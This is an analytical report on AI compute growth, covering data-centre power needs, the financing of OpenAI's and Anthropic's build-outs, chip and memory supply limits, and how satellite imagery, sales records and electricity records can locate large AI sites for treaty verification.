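Colossus was built unusually fast, but other companies were building on a similar scale. Epoch AI found in June 2026 that the record for computing power at a single data centre had doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3 times a year. Google, xAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta have each held the record in that time. The trend is based on only ten observations. When Epoch varied the data within their likely errors, most estimates of the growth rate fell between 2.3 and 5.1 times a year.

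Pilz and colleagues found slower growth over a longer period. They estimate that performance grew 2.5 times a year and power needs doubled each year, based on systems that opened between 2019 and early 2025 and ranked among the world's ten most powerful at the time. Power needs grew more slowly than performance because chips became about a third more efficient each year. If efficiency has kept improving at that rate, Epoch's figure of 3.3-fold annual growth in computing power implies that the largest site's power needs have grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024.

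Pilz and colleagues extended the longer-term trend and expected the leading system of June 2026 to have 500,000 H100-equivalents and need 600 MW. Both figures were about twice as high for Colossus 2, which put it roughly a year ahead of the trend.

Epoch AI expects no data centre to be meaningfully larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. Growth in the size of the largest site should then resume as Google and Meta complete several very large sites. The biggest of these, Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana, should have about 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. Epoch describes this as a return to trend, although its fitted trend line would reach about 5 million by then.

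### Projections for 2030

Pilz and colleagues calculate that the leading AI supercomputer of 2030 will need about 9 GW, the output of nine nuclear reactors, if power needs keep doubling every year. They say a 2 GW system in 2028 is likely to be feasible, but they expect 9 GW at one site to face severe problems with permits and equipment. They think power will probably limit growth before chips or money do.

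EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a joint study by the American power industry's research institute and Epoch AI, forecasts the needs of the largest training run instead of the largest site. The method divides the growth in training compute by the growth in everything that reduces the power needed. For example, if compute grows 4.5 times a year, chips do 40% more work per watt and runs last 15% longer, power has to grow by

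4.5 ÷ (1.4 × 1.15) ≈ 2.8 times a year.

The study projects that the power needed for the largest training run will grow 2.2 to 2.9 times a year, from just over 100 MW in 2025 to between 4 and 16 GW in 2030. The higher figures assume that developers will add chips to make up for runs that can't get much longer, but developers may let compute grow more slowly instead. Epoch AI warns that the forecast does not model whether anyone could supply so much power.

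Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin is the largest single site under construction on Epoch AI's list. It should reach about 2.3 GW of IT power in 2028, or about 2.7 GW with cooling. Going from there to 9 GW by mid-2030 would require growth of about 1.8 times a year, slightly below the historical rate. Developers could avoid needing a single site that large by spreading a training run over several sites, as Google has already done.

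Together, the 96 AI data centres that Epoch AI tracks can draw 19.6 GW, including cooling, compared with New York City's peak demand of 11 GW. If they drew 70% of that on average, they would use about 120 terawatt-hours a year, or roughly 3% of American electricity generation, though some of the sites are outside the United States. Epoch and EPRI consider more than 100 GW of AI capacity worldwide plausible by 2030, with more than 50 GW in the United States.

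The American figure is well above the 30 GW that Epoch's 2024 forecast allowed for AI. If companies divided the supply as that forecast assumed, 50 GW would leave about 13 GW for the largest training run instead of 8 GW.

### Does electricity limit growth?

People who think electricity will hold AI back point first to the long waits for power. Cleanview puts the wait for a grid connection at more than five years in Virginia and in PJM, the large regional grid that includes it. Building a power plant on site also means waiting for equipment. The Vanguard USA cites an Oak Ridge report that puts waits for some large gas turbines at over five years. SpaceX has begun making its own turbine blades to get generators sooner.

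Other developers may also find it hard to copy xAI's approach. Cleanview reports that xAI accounts for 67% of the order book of Solaris, the company that rents it most of its turbines. When one developer takes two-thirds of a supplier's orders, the next will have a harder time finding turbines that can start within months. Local politics can also stop projects. Lordstown, Ohio, where OpenAI's Stargate programme has a site, has banned future data centres. Epoch AI lists financing and equipment as further obstacles for Stargate.

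Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled a 100 MW American data centre and found that a year's delay would cost its owner about $550 million over the centre's life, while doubling the price of electricity would cost $441 million. Electricity comes to less than 5% of revenue in their main case, so a developer can pay far more than the usual price for power and still profit from opening early. They caution that much of the relevant data is private and that many of their assumptions are open to dispute.

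xAI's own spending supports them. At an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour and 70% average use, 1.3 GW would cost about $640 million a year, which is small beside a capital cost of $35.8 billion. SpaceX agreed in 2026 to spend about $2.9 billion on turbines. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for capacity at the two Colossus sites, so its rent would cover the turbines in under two and a half months.

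Solar panels with batteries would avoid the wait for a grid connection or turbines, but Colossus offers little evidence so far that they can power a large site. A 100 MW solar project is under construction at Colossus 1. If its output averages a quarter of its maximum, which is typical for a sunny site, it will supply about 25 MW to computers that can draw 340 MW. Running all of Colossus 2 on solar power would take several gigawatts of panels and enough batteries to last through the night.

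The two sides are mostly talking about different things. AI companies can outbid other buyers for a turbine or a grid connection because electricity costs them little compared with chips, but outbidding others does not create more turbines. Higher prices should lead manufacturers to expand, but new factories take years, and until then a developer that gets power sooner does so partly by delaying others. Electricity is therefore more likely to slow the industry as a whole than to stop its richest companies from building a few very large sites.

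Musk has said that Colossus 2 will have about 1.2 million of Nvidia's current chips by the end of 2026. Epoch's projection for February 2027 works out to about 720,000. This assumes xAI brings in mobile coolers, because Epoch expects the permanent cooling to support only about 1.4 GW of the planned 1.5 GW.

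## OpenAI's spending plans, and the supply of capital, chips and memory

A developer with enough power for a site like Colossus 2 must still buy tens of billions of dollars' worth of chips and wait for a few manufacturers to make them. OpenAI is a good test of both limits, because it plans to spend more on computing than it earns and expects other companies to finance much of the building.

### Announced, contracted, financed and built

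In January 2025 OpenAI, the Japanese investor SoftBank and the software company Oracle announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion over four years on American data centres for OpenAI, starting with $100 billion immediately. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion, so $500 billion would pay for about 13 GW. That is two-thirds of the combined capacity of the 96 sites that Epoch tracks.

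In November 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, put the company's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. Three months later OpenAI told investors to expect about $600 billion in compute spending by 2030. A company presentation from July 2026, reported by the Financial Times, gives a figure of $856 billion for 2026 to 2030. Stan (2026) cautions in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* that the July figure covers infrastructure as well as computing power, so part of the increase may be a change of definition. The July plan averages $171 billion a year, close to the $175 billion a year implied by the $1.4 trillion that OpenAI had seemed to retreat from.

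Contracts cover part of these plans. In late 2025, Microsoft announced that OpenAI had agreed to buy another $250 billion of its cloud services, and Amazon announced a similar agreement for $38 billion, with payments in both cases spread over several years. According to Epoch AI (2026), OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026.

| Stage | Figure for OpenAI | Where it comes from |
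|---|---|---|
| Announced, January 2025 | $500 billion over four years | Public announcement |
| Target, February 2026 | About $600 billion by 2030 | OpenAI's statement to investors |
| Planned, July 2026 | $856 billion, 2026–2030 | Unpublished presentation |
| Committed for 2026 | About $50 billion | Epoch AI |
| In use, end of 2025 | About 1.7 million H100-equivalents | Epoch's conversion of OpenAI's stated power capacity |

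It is harder to say how much of the plan is already financed. OpenAI reportedly rents most of its computing, so its landlords and cloud suppliers borrow or spend the money first and OpenAI pays them back over time. According to Stan, this is why OpenAI's planned spending could rise while the cash it expected to use fell.

The July presentation shows revenue growing from about $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030. If revenue grew at a steady rate, it would total about $760 billion over the five years, less than the computing bill alone. OpenAI expected its free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment, to be minus $278 billion over that period. In May it had projected about minus $305 billion.

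Newer figures come from unnamed sources. In The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026), people familiar with the company's finances expect it to burn through $45 billion in cash in 2026, roughly 80% above an earlier forecast, and $40 billion in 2027. According to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026), the same report also forecasts that revenue will triple to $105 billion in 2027. If revenue reached that level and then grew steadily, the five-year total would be about $880 billion, just above the computing bill, leaving little for salaries and other expenses.

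OpenAI will therefore need investors for years, and they may be getting harder to persuade. Denar.mk's *„OpenAI“ очекува годинава да потроши 45 милијарди долари*, a Macedonian summary of agency reports, says the company is seeking $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, down from an initial target of at least $30 billion at $1.4 trillion. At its 2026 rate of cash use, OpenAI would spend $20 billion in a little over five months.

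### Where the money comes from

Most of the money has come from the large cloud companies, which build data centres, use some of the capacity themselves and rent out the rest. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* puts their capital expenditure at $416 billion in 2025 and $777 billion in 2026. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up 2026 guidance from Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft and gets $720–740 billion. These four companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Vanguard's and Fitzgerald's annual totals may cover different companies, and neither is limited to AI.

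Until 2026 these companies could pay for all this with cash from their ordinary business. Epoch AI used their filings to compare what Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle spend on property and equipment with the cash their operations bring in. Spending was growing about 70% a year and cash from operations about 23%, so spending would overtake it around the third quarter of 2026. Alphabet, Google's parent, was due to reach that point in early 2027. It reached it in the second quarter of 2026, and in the third quarter it spent $9.07 billion more than it brought in, according to The Business Times' *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens* (2026).

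Companies in that position can borrow or sell shares. In the same quarter Alphabet issued $28.7 billion of debt and sold $12.4 billion of stock, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours* (2026). Axios' *Wall Street is raining unprecedented cash on the hyperscalers* (2026) reports that the five companies together had raised $255 billion from bonds and shares by early June, more than twice as much as in all of 2025. Companies can also lease, which commits them to years of payments but takes little cash at signing, so Epoch's comparison leaves out most of that spending.

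AI developers have a shorter record of earnings than the cloud companies and need more help to borrow. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) explains how Anthropic got that help. In November 2025, with less than $9 billion in annualized revenue, Anthropic announced a $50 billion plan for American data centres. Epoch later traced nearly $50 billion of debt connected with the plan.

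The larger part pays for more than 1 GW of TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs with Broadcom. Investors committed $34.5 billion to a company created to buy the chips in about 16 stages and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's payments repay the debt. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can claim the chips, and Broadcom covers remaining losses on $30 billion of the debt. Most of this protected debt pays 5.75% interest, while the unprotected $4.5 billion pays 8.5%, partly because the protected lenders are also repaid first.

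The other $15.2 billion pays to build five data centres with 1.43 GW of capacity. The cloud company Fluidstack will rent them on Anthropic's behalf, and Google has promised to cover some of the losses if Fluidstack defaults.

Epoch concludes that financing is unlikely to be the first limit on frontier computing. Lenders arranged much of this financing before Anthropic's annualized revenue jumped from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion in May 2026, so they were willing to lend in expectation of growth. By Epoch's figures, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's spending has been growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

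The case is less reassuring about whether much larger sums can be raised, because it relied heavily on guarantees. Broadcom and its financial partners want to extend the arrangement to more than 20 GW of computing by 2028. At the price of the first deal, that would cost close to $700 billion. Broadcom would have to guarantee far more debt than it has so far, and Google's parent is already spending more cash than it takes in.

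### What would stop the money

These loans depend on revenue that the borrowers expect but do not yet have. Epoch AI calls it a natural first assumption that the leading developers cannot keep tripling or quadrupling their sales each year once they approach the size of the world's largest companies. On that assumption, annual growth would slow to 100%, then 50%, and later 20–30%. A developer that had signed leases expecting its sales to keep tripling would still owe the rent.

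A fall in the value of computing would hurt lenders too, because the chips are their collateral. Around the start of December 2026, The Information reported unsold Nvidia servers and falling rental rates. If rental rates keep falling, a lender that repossesses chips will recover less, and the next borrower will pay a higher interest rate or need a bigger guarantee.

Shareholders could also lose patience. Alphabet's shares fell more than 10% after its third-quarter results. Bank of America estimates that the large cloud companies' capital expenditure could reach $1.163 trillion in 2027 and leave them about $163 billion short of cash, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). In Vanguard's series, analysts expect spending of about $1.1 trillion in 2027 and then almost no growth through 2030.

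Such forecasts have been much too low before. The Next Web (2026) notes that analysts' average estimate for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July. The one cut in Fitzgerald's latest figures was Microsoft's. It lowered its guidance by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity, not because money was short.

### From design to finished chip

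Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon design most of the AI chips used outside China but do not manufacture them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, on thin discs called wafers. It needs extreme ultraviolet lithography machines to print the finest circuit patterns, and only the Dutch company ASML makes those machines. TSMC then mounts each logic die next to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which hold data and feed it to the die quickly. This step, called advanced packaging, uses a layer of silicon wiring because ordinary packaging cannot fit enough connections between the parts. Only SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States supply HBM.

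Epoch AI estimates how much of the world's supply the four designers took in 2025.

| Step | Suppliers | Share taken by the four designers, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced logic | TSMC, about 90% of world output | About 12% |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | Over 90% |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Over 90% |

Phones and personal computers use most of the advanced logic, so a chip designer that needs more can outbid other buyers. Nearly all of the packaging and high-bandwidth memory already goes to AI, so making more AI chips requires building more factories.

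Packaging limited AI chip production most in late 2024 and early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). TSMC expanded its packaging capacity from roughly 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 two years later. Memory then became the main shortage. Each new generation of chips has more memory, and by late 2025 memory made up about two-thirds of the cost of a chip's components.

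Memory supply is still a limit in late 2026. SK Hynix told investors in October that its memory was effectively sold out through 2029, according to *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029* (Korea JoongAng Daily, 2026). The company has long-term agreements with 14 large customers, covering more than half of its capacity in 2027 and 2028. It expects the shortage to continue until 2030, according to *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (Ganglani, 2026). Customers have also reserved all the HBM4, the newest generation of high-bandwidth memory, that Samsung plans to make in 2027.

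Memory makers benefit when customers fear a long shortage and sign longer contracts at higher prices. But the makers are also spending as if they believe their own forecasts. Dir.bg's *Samsung предупреди за още по-тежък недостиг на памети през 2027 г* (2026) reports that Samsung will raise its capital expenditure by 62% in 2026, to $63 billion, and still expects the shortage to worsen in 2027. One reason is that the next generations of HBM use larger dies, so each wafer yields fewer. Samsung is also converting lines that make ordinary memory, and CNews, a Russian technology site, reports that Samsung expects worldwide smartphone shipments to fall by more than 10% in 2026.

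The supply of logic chips could become the next serious constraint as Nvidia's new Rubin chips move to TSMC's 3-nanometre process, which other customers also want. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in October that demand still far exceeded supply and that he could not tell whether the gap would widen, according to *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (郑, 2026).

New chip factories take a year or two to add supply, even for a company with plenty of cash. TSMC announced another 3-nanometre factory in Taiwan that should reach volume production in the first half of 2028, according to Wallstreetcn's transcript of TSMC's October 2026 investor call. Its second Arizona factory was already standing that month, but TSMC still had to finish installing the machines and did not expect volume production before the third quarter of 2027. TSMC plans to invest $60–64 billion in 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's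 *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026), and more in later years.

Buyers can pay to get memory ahead of others. Large customers have reportedly offered to fund new SK Hynix production lines and the ASML machines in them, but the lines would still have to be built before they could produce any memory.

### How fast computing power is growing

In October 2026 Epoch AI found that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, down from about 6 in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 first sold in large numbers. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the slowdown is not statistically significant and could be a pause before Nvidia's Rubin chips.

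The world's stock of AI compute had passed 15 million H100-equivalents by January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). If the stock also grows 2.5 times a year, it will pass 100 million early in 2028. In 2024, Epoch forecast that about that many would be available for training in 2030, although much of the actual stock will be used to answer users' questions instead.

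Higher spending accounts for more of this growth than better chips do. Capital expenditure has been rising by about 75% a year, so for computing power to grow 2.5-fold a year, each dollar has to buy about 1.4 times as much computing as the year before, which is close to the improvement researchers have measured. If spending flattened after 2027, as the analysts in Vanguard's series expect, new computing power would grow only about 1.4-fold a year. A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030 would then take up a much larger share of the world's chips.

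### A national project

A government could speed up the largest training runs by pooling chips that companies now use separately. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) estimates what the United States could achieve if it tried. The estimate assumes plenty of money and political support, and does not account for secrecy.

At its peak, the Apollo programme took 0.8% of American GDP. The same share today would be about $244 billion a year. Berg and Ho suppose that the project spends that much for three years, 80% of it on hardware, and that a dollar buys 30% more computing each year. A 100-day run on the resulting chips, at 40% utilization and in 8-bit arithmetic, would perform 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. They check this by extending the trend in Nvidia's American sales, which gives 27 million H100-equivalents and 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Overall, they estimate a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP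 by the end of 2027, about two years earlier than on the existing trend. Pooling existing chips without extra spending would bring scaling forward by about one year.

Private spending has since overtaken the $244 billion budget in this scenario. The four companies in Fitzgerald's count will spend about three times that in 2026 alone, so the government would mainly contribute by bringing the chips together. If the project began buying in late 2026, most of the memory would already be promised to other buyers. The Defense Production Act, which Berg and Ho would use to get power equipment sooner, lets Washington put its orders first with American suppliers, but the memory makers SK Hynix and Samsung are Korean and the chipmaker TSMC is Taiwanese.

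Berg and Ho's estimate that 27 million H100-equivalents would need 7.4 GW looks too low. They apparently assume that chips working at 40% of their top speed draw only 40% of their full power. At Colossus 2's ratio of power to computing in June 2026, the same number would need about 23 GW. Chips delivered in 2027 should be more efficient, but probably not three times as efficient.

They acknowledge other doubts. A war over Taiwan might prompt a national project while cutting off its supply of chips. A developer also needs smaller test runs before it can safely attempt a run hundreds of times larger than any previous one, and those tests take time whatever the budget.

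### What the accounts reveal

Anyone can follow much of this supply chain from published accounts. TSMC reports its revenue by manufacturing process, and Epoch divides that revenue by an estimated price per wafer to estimate how many wafers it made. Micron publishes estimates of the whole market for high-bandwidth memory. Nvidia reports data-centre revenue, which analysts divide by estimated chip prices to estimate how many chips it sold, and its balance sheet shows whether unsold stock is building up. These sources can be checked against one another, because the chips a designer sells require wafers, packaging and memory from other companies.

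The results are good for totals but too rough for finding a single buyer. In its chip database, Epoch AI estimates that about 680,000 H100s and H200s were sold in the last quarter of 2024, with a 90% range of 580,000 to 797,000. That range spans 217,000 chips, so an order of 100,000, as many as Colossus 1 had when it opened, would fit within the uncertainty. The estimates for Huawei, China's main AI chip designer, are even less reliable because Epoch has no revenue figures to base them on, and it warns readers not to take their ranges literally.

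Suppliers know far more than they publish. TSMC makes the logic for a chip about 16 weeks before it ships, and memory contracts run for up to five years, so several companies would know about a very large order long before any data center needed power. With supply this tight, the order would also take chips from customers who were expecting them. Epoch AI estimated that Broadcom shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026. An order for one million H100-equivalents, slightly fewer than Colossus 2 holds, would be half of that. An order for 10,000, which could match GPT-4's training run in 100 days, would be 0.5%, and no supplier would have reason to notice it.

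Even a supplier that knows its customer may not know who will use the chips. The formal owner of Anthropic's TPUs is AI XPV Platform, the company that borrowed the $34.5 billion. Outsiders can connect it to Anthropic because the companies and their lenders disclosed the deal. A dealer that buys from a server maker and resells to someone else has no such reason to disclose the final user. Export controls therefore depend on following chips after the first sale.

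## Epoch AI's satellite survey, and what outsiders can find

Sales figures show roughly how many AI chips exist, but not where they are. To find out, Epoch AI keeps a public survey of large AI data centres, which it compiles mainly from satellite images, local permits and company statements. SemiAnalysis sells a similar database to businesses, but Epoch publishes its method as well as its results, so anyone can judge how much outsiders can see.

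### From a lead to a number of chips

Epoch AI's researchers usually start with a tip. Epoch's *Methodology* lists company announcements, news stories, social media posts and other databases as sources of leads. For example, the researchers learned of Amazon's data centres in Mississippi from The New York Times. They knew only the county, so they searched images of it for freshly cleared land and recognized the buildings because they resembled an Amazon site in Indiana. They find some sites by accident, as when they were looking for part of a Meta data centre in New Albany, Ohio, and came across new Amazon and Microsoft sites nearby.

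A data centre can look like a warehouse from above, but the combination of cooling equipment around the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and a substation distinguishes it. Local permits add detail. Diesel generators pollute the air, so operators normally need an air-quality permit, and the paperwork gives the number of generators and the capacity of each.

Cooling equipment is the main clue to a site's size. Nearly all the electricity that computers use turns into heat, so the cooling a building needs depends on the power its computers draw. Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch told 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that the team wants to know power first because it can then estimate computing and cost. Epoch fitted a model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, which relates a unit's capacity to the number of its fans, their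 diameter and the floor space it takes up. The model gives

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead.

The overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies. To get the whole site's power capacity, Epoch by default adds 20% to IT power for the large cloud companies and 40% for xAI and others.

Epoch then works out which chips are inside. If nobody has disclosed them, it assumes the types that the owner was buying about three months earlier. It divides IT power by the power each chip needs, including a share of the servers and networking, and converts the resulting number of chips into H100-equivalents. It also estimates cost from power.

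### One building at Abilene

OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, was in an Epoch database of chip clusters before the survey began. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* dates the clearing of land for the first two buildings to 31 May 2024. By late June 2025, Building 1 had its chillers, rectangular cooling units with 24 fans each. An image from 26 September showed cars neatly parked beside Building 1, and trucks and construction equipment around Building 2. Epoch concluded that Building 1 was in full operation and Building 2 was not.

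Epoch compared six estimates of power use, based on company reports, cooling equipment and chip counts. They ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, including cooling, and Epoch settled on 147 MW, of which 103 MW is IT power. That much IT power can run about 50,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, at roughly 2.1 kilowatts each with servers and networking. One GB200 does about 2.5 times as many operations per second as an H100, so the building holds 127,000 H100-equivalents. At $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, the building cost about $3.9 billion.

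In September 2026 an Oracle executive told investors that six of the eight buildings, with 618 MW, had been delivered to OpenAI. That is exactly 103 MW per building. But Crusoe, the company developing the site, had already reported that figure, so the match is weak evidence of how well Epoch could have done from images alone.

Images were less reliable for dating the start of operations. Buildings 3 and 4 looked complete from outside on 24 March 2026, yet a month later Oracle reported only 200 MW in operation, about what the first two buildings supply. Epoch estimates that Buildings 3 and 4 opened in late May. It also estimates that all eight buildings were running by November 2026, with 824 MW and about 1.02 million H100-equivalents. It extrapolated the date for the last two from the pace of Building 3.

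### How large the errors are

In the two cases where Epoch obtained a site's true cooling capacity, its model was almost exactly right. Where Epoch compared the model with another figure, such as an estimate based on the number of chips, the model gave between 77% and 118% of that figure. Epoch had adjusted the model using the same reference data, so errors at new sites could be larger. More cautiously, Epoch expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Based on manufacturers' specifications, the true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice what the model predicts.

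Even an accurate estimate of a building's cooling capacity doesn't establish how much power its computers use. At one Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch counted seven cooling towers with two large fans each and calculated 210.5 MW of cooling, nearly identical to the capacity listed in a permit. But Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* gives only 79 MW of IT power per building. Google may have installed spare cooling or planned for hotter chips, but Epoch does not explain the gap.

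Misidentifying the equipment can cause worse errors. Epoch once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, which it recognized as unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious cooling fans outside, although a single data centre can house tens of thousands of chips.

Converting power to computing adds another uncertainty. Two sites in northern China have almost the same IT power, about 170 MW. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates 81,000 H100-equivalents at the first, while Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* estimates 32,000 at the second. The Alibaba estimate is lower because it assumes the site uses the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia designed to comply with American export controls. With the chips used at Abilene, the same power would support about 209,000 H100-equivalents. If a site had those chips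 and an analyst assumed H20s, the analyst would underestimate its computing power more than sixfold, even with a perfect estimate of its electricity.

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study computing power and AI policy, argued in late 2024 that the number of chips, their type and their power use are hard to determine from satellite images. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* accepts that images cannot show chips but defends using them to follow construction and roughly estimate capacity. For the first Colossus site, it gives a capacity range of about 200 to 500 MW, based on Epoch's calculations, compared with a published capacity of 300 MW.

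### Low coverage and successful hiding

At its launch in November 2025, the survey covered 13 American sites with about 2.5 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) estimated this to be roughly 15% of the AI computing power delivered worldwide. Coverage reached 44% by September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and 46% by 3 December, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%.

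The half missing from Epoch's survey is not necessarily hidden. Epoch started with a few very large American sites and added others over time. The survey mostly leaves out data centres that opened before 2024, and Epoch has not yet catalogued many sites below 100 MW, which could together hold a lot of chips. Coverage tripled in 13 months largely because Epoch examined more sites. Epoch looked for the largest sites first, so it thinks there are probably few bigger than those it has found.

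The coverage figure also doesn't rule out concealment. Epoch cannot tell how much of the missing computing power is in ordinary data centres it hasn't examined and how much, if any, is deliberately hidden. A better test would be to learn of a large secret site from another source and check whether satellite analysts had missed it.

Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* repeats a Bloomberg report, based on one unnamed source, that the Chinese developer Z.ai has finished a 1-gigawatt data center in China and switched on part of it. At full power, it would rival the largest sites on Epoch's list, where the top five are all outside China. If the report is right, analysts should be able to look for the buildings in older satellite images and work out how long they went unnoticed.

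Images are most useful when analysts already know where to look. The Federation of American Scientists followed a planned 100 MW data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, and inexpensive images were enough to show that a public announcement had exaggerated progress. In April 2025 the developer, Khazna, said the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and what looked like the steel frame was only nearing completion in August. The company had first promised to open by the third quarter of 2025, then moved completion of an "initial project phase" to December 2026.

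### How small a site can be found

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) examine when a treaty limiting AI development would become unenforceable. They divide enforcement into monitoring known chips, tracking new ones and finding hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the compute needed to break the treaty shrinks. If inspectors could track every new chip from the factory, they would need to search for hidden ones only once, when a country joined.

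Ownership records give such a search a starting point. Of the 20.2 million chips in Epoch's data, 15.7 million belong to known companies. Another 1.12 million belong to Chinese companies and 3.36 million to other owners, some of them unknown. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace many of these too, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They treat that number as a rough ceiling on the largest hidden cluster. Abilene has about a million H100-equivalents, so even a hidden cluster of its size would fit under the ceiling.

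"Traced" also overstates the precision of the data. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* divides estimated sales among buyers using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports. It does not follow individual chips. Its totals are in H100-equivalents, and its estimates for China leave out smuggled chips. A company's total does not show which buildings its chips are in.

Finding the buildings depends mostly on spotting their cooling equipment, which is more ordinary at smaller sites. The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's description with the amount of training each site could do in 100 days at 40% utilization.

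| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Typical cooling equipment | Training in 100 days | Similar past run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | GPT-4 (2.1 × 10²⁵) |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on hospitals and hotels | 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | DeepSeek-V3 (3.3 × 10²⁴) |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Small air-conditioning units, common on shops and offices | 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP | GPT-3 (3 × 10²³) |

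The power figures are round numbers, and 10,000 actual H100s would need closer to 14 MW with cooling. A site of that size fits into about 2,000 square metres. Cooling towers would look out of place there, because only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have one. A site with 100 H100-equivalents fits into a 12-metre shipping container.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can still find most sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is trying to hide them, and that detection gets much harder below that size. They cannot rule out deliberately hidden sites of between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents.

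The 10 MW figure relies mainly on a test of one image classifier, published by Joshua Clymer in 2025. The classifier found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which were 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. Because the sample had no data centres between 3.2 and 10 MW, the real limit could lie anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure relies on one open-source analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

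Finding every data centre in a sample is also easier than finding every data centre in a country. If a classifier wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary buildings, a search of a million large buildings would produce 10,000 false alarms for people to check. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that images alone could reliably find even data centres of 50 to 100 MW or more unless the location was already known, because the buildings may look too generic. Amazon's halls without visible cooling support that doubt. The 10 MW figure is more believable for a search that also uses permits, sales records and informants.

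The limit is on heat, so more computing fits below it as chips improve. Epoch projects that a fourth building at Google's Omaha site will open in 2028 with 79 MW of IT power and about 304,000 H100-equivalents. At that ratio, 10 MW would support about 38,000 H100-equivalents instead of 10,000. If the detection limit stayed at 10 MW, a site just below it could then do nearly four times as much training as one using H100s.

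### What fits below the limit

A site at the limit could match GPT-4's training run but would fall far short of Grok 4's, so whether the limit is low enough depends on what observers want to prevent. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposed agreements that would ban training runs above a fixed size, which is 10²⁴ FLOP in the strictest, 10²⁵ in another, and 10²⁷ in the other two.

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents would pass 10²⁵ FLOP in 29 days but would need about eight years to reach 10²⁷. Finding every site above 10 MW would therefore do much to enforce the two loosest limits. It would not be enough to enforce the strictest, because a site a tenth as large could exceed 10²⁴ FLOP in a month. Any treaty would also have to lower its limit as methods improve.

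### Electricity records

An observer with access to a utility's records could look for customers that use a lot of electricity day and night. A data centre's demand stays fairly steady, while offices and shops use much less at night. But many other businesses that run around the clock have the same pattern, including aluminium smelters, chip factories, paper mills and chemical plants.

Cryptocurrency mines are an even closer match, because they are also buildings full of computers. American officials have identified 137 with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each. Pilz and Heim estimated in 2023 that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, and thought this was probably an undercount. To identify one AI project by its electricity use, an investigator would have to rule out all of these as well as the factories.

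At 1 MW, the candidates also include large hospitals, hotels, cold-storage warehouses and supermarkets. Millions of American businesses use about 0.1 MW.

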